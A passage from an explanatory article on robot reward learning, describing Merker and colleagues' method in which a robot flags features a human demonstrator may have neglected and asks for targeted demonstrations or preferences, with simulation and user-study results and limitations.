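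This test looks for high variance, so it is poorly suited to finding features that stay constant, which Merker and colleagues list as one cause of underspecification. If the laptop always stood in a far corner, every path would keep about the same distance from it, and the robot would conclude that the person had been careful.

In step 7, the robot minimises

−Σ log P(τ | θ, β_original) − Σ log P(τ | θ, β_requested)

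where the first sum covers the original demonstrations and the second the requested ones. For the original demonstrations, attention is low on the neglected features and high on the rest. For the requested ones it is the reverse.

### Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations

In an invented example that shows why the attention values matter, a robot can choose from four paths, with the cup upright or tilted and the arm far from the laptop or near it. An upright cup scores 1 on the first feature and a tilted cup scores 0. A far path scores 1 on the second feature and a near path scores 0. The person gives four demonstrations, all with the cup upright, two far from the laptop and two near it.

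Under reward A, only the cup matters, so the weights are 1 and 0. Under reward B, both features matter equally, so the weights are 1 and 1. Attention is 3 for a feature the person attends to and 0 for one they ignore.

| Demonstrations | Assumed attention | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first four | Cup and laptop | 0.051 | 0.0017 |
| The first four | Cup only | 0.051 | 0.051 |
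| One requested path, far | Laptop only | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| One requested path, near | Laptop only | 0.25 | 0.02 |

If the robot assumes the person attended to everything, the first four demonstrations favour A by about 30 to 1, and the robot learns to disregard the laptop. If it assumes the person attended only to the cup, those demonstrations fit both rewards equally well. A requested path that stays far from the laptop then favours B by about 2 to 1, and three such paths favour it by about 7 to 1. The evidence builds up slowly because a person who didn't care about the laptop would still choose a path far from it half the time. A single path near the laptop is more informative, favouring A by about 10 to 1.

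### How this differs from correcting a classifier

The robot explains what it may have overlooked, whereas an explanation correction in CAIPI can only reject something the model relied on. The person answers with behaviour, which can show how far is far enough without anyone giving a number. Discriminative feature feedback instead requires the teacher to name the feature.

This is only partly active learning, because the robot chooses the feature and the person chooses the path. In an earlier method, from *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the robot asked people which features mattered as well as which behaviour they preferred.

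The robot bases its statement of uncertainty on the variance of the demonstrations, not on the learned reward, which may have given the laptop a weight of zero without any indication of uncertainty. The statement can therefore be accurate about a gap in the teaching and still not show the person how the robot would behave near a laptop.

### Simulated demonstrations

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup over a cluttered table. Four features mattered: staying away from a laptop, staying away from a person, keeping close to the table and holding the cup upright. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. The researchers scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest, relative to the range of true rewards across all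 10,000 test paths.

The researchers compared the method with four alternatives: one that asked about new random features for each demonstration, one that kept asking about the same random features, one without the attention values, and one that always knew the neglected features. With one neglected feature, the method beat both random alternatives in all four cases and came close to the one that always knew the neglected feature. The gain mattered less for height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway. With two neglected features, the advantage varied between pairs.

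The method also matched or beat random requests after the researchers added four irrelevant features (the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). A language model, GPT-5.2, filtered the feature list first.

These simulations favour the method because the simulated people chose paths by the same formula the robot used to interpret them. The reference distributions came from simulated people of the same kind. Merker and colleagues consider the set-up conservative in one respect, since real people asked about the laptop would probably still consider other things. But they can also misunderstand the request.

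### Twelve people and a real robot arm

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. They told everyone the four goals in advance, so nobody had reason to be indifferent to any of them. Each person taught the robot with no guidance, after watching it move as it had learned to, and after an explanation naming the neglected feature, which was always correct. In each of these three conditions, people gave three demonstrations for a task in which the robot had learned too little about keeping away from people, and three for a task in which it had learned too little about the laptop.

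| Measure | No guidance | Watching the robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Tasks in which people said they emphasised the neglected feature | 20 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only explanations improved the reward, and the difference from the other two conditions was significant. But the robot used the attention values only for demonstrations that followed an explanation. Merker and colleagues justify this by arguing that, without an explanation, the robot has no information about what a person was attending to. The explanation condition scored −0.017 without those values, about the same as the others. When the robot used them in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

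Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The study doesn't establish the paper's claim that people gave more useful demonstrations after an explanation. The improvement was also small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths.

Explanations changed what people did. People were less consistent on the features that the robot had not named, as the attention values assume. This may be why the reward got worse without the attention values, since the robot would then have treated the inconsistency as evidence that the other goals mattered less. Watching the robot seems to have misled some people about what was wrong. In nine of the 24 tasks they emphasised only other features, compared with four without guidance.

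People's average distance on the named feature hardly changed, but individual distances varied more. Some people took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as possible. The explanation identified the feature to think about but not what kind of demonstration would help, and the researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

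Workload and time per demonstration did not differ significantly between conditions. People had to move the same arm through the same task in each one, so an explanation could save little physical effort. Explanations might reduce the number of demonstrations people need to give, but everyone gave the same number here. Some people preferred being told where to focus, while others found it easier to repair a path they had just seen.

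### Choosing between two paths

A later paper by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the requested demonstrations with an easier question. The robot shows two simulated paths, names the feature it is uncertain about and asks which path the person prefers. This is closer to ordinary active learning, because the robot also selects the examples. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about neglected ones and picks the pair of paths for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

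In simulations without explanations, discarding the misleading information raised the reward score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard preference learning. The largest gain was 30.8%. But if the robot wrongly infers that the person neglected a feature, it discards a weight it had learned correctly and has to relearn it.

In a study with 12 participants, explanations improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer, with workload falling from about 25 to 17 out of 100. As before, the explanation changes both what people attend to and how the robot interprets their answers, so the result can't be attributed to attention alone. Participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, and some disliked having to judge a path by one feature. The simulations support this objection, because when the person had neglected only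 one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined as the robot did not learn how to balance that feature against the others.

Answering these questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 out of 100) than guiding the arm was for participants in the earlier study (31.7). Overall workload was not significantly lower.

### Features missing from the list

The most serious limit is that both methods need a list of possible features in advance, and the language model can only remove items from that list. If the list doesn't include distance to the laptop, the robot can't measure how much that distance varies, ask about it or give it a weight. Even if the person demonstrated the right distance perfectly, the robot would have no way to represent it.

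Other methods can extend the list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to identify and define missing features without human input. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people type corrections, which a language model uses to add, broaden or remove features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for example, the robot might learn to avoid all electronic devices. In a simulated navigation task that required all three kinds of edit, this method scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for the 2024 method, which only adds features. But a person has to notice the robot's mistake first, whereas the robot in Merker and colleagues' work looks for gaps in what it has been taught.

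Relying on a language model's common sense works poorly for people with unusual preferences. The typed-correction method fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. The filter in Merker and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because it is instructed to reject any feature whose relevance is unclear. Someone who wants the robot to keep well away from a wooden bowl, perhaps because it is an heirloom, might not show this in the demonstrations. The filter would probably remove the bowl from the list, so the robot would never ask about it.
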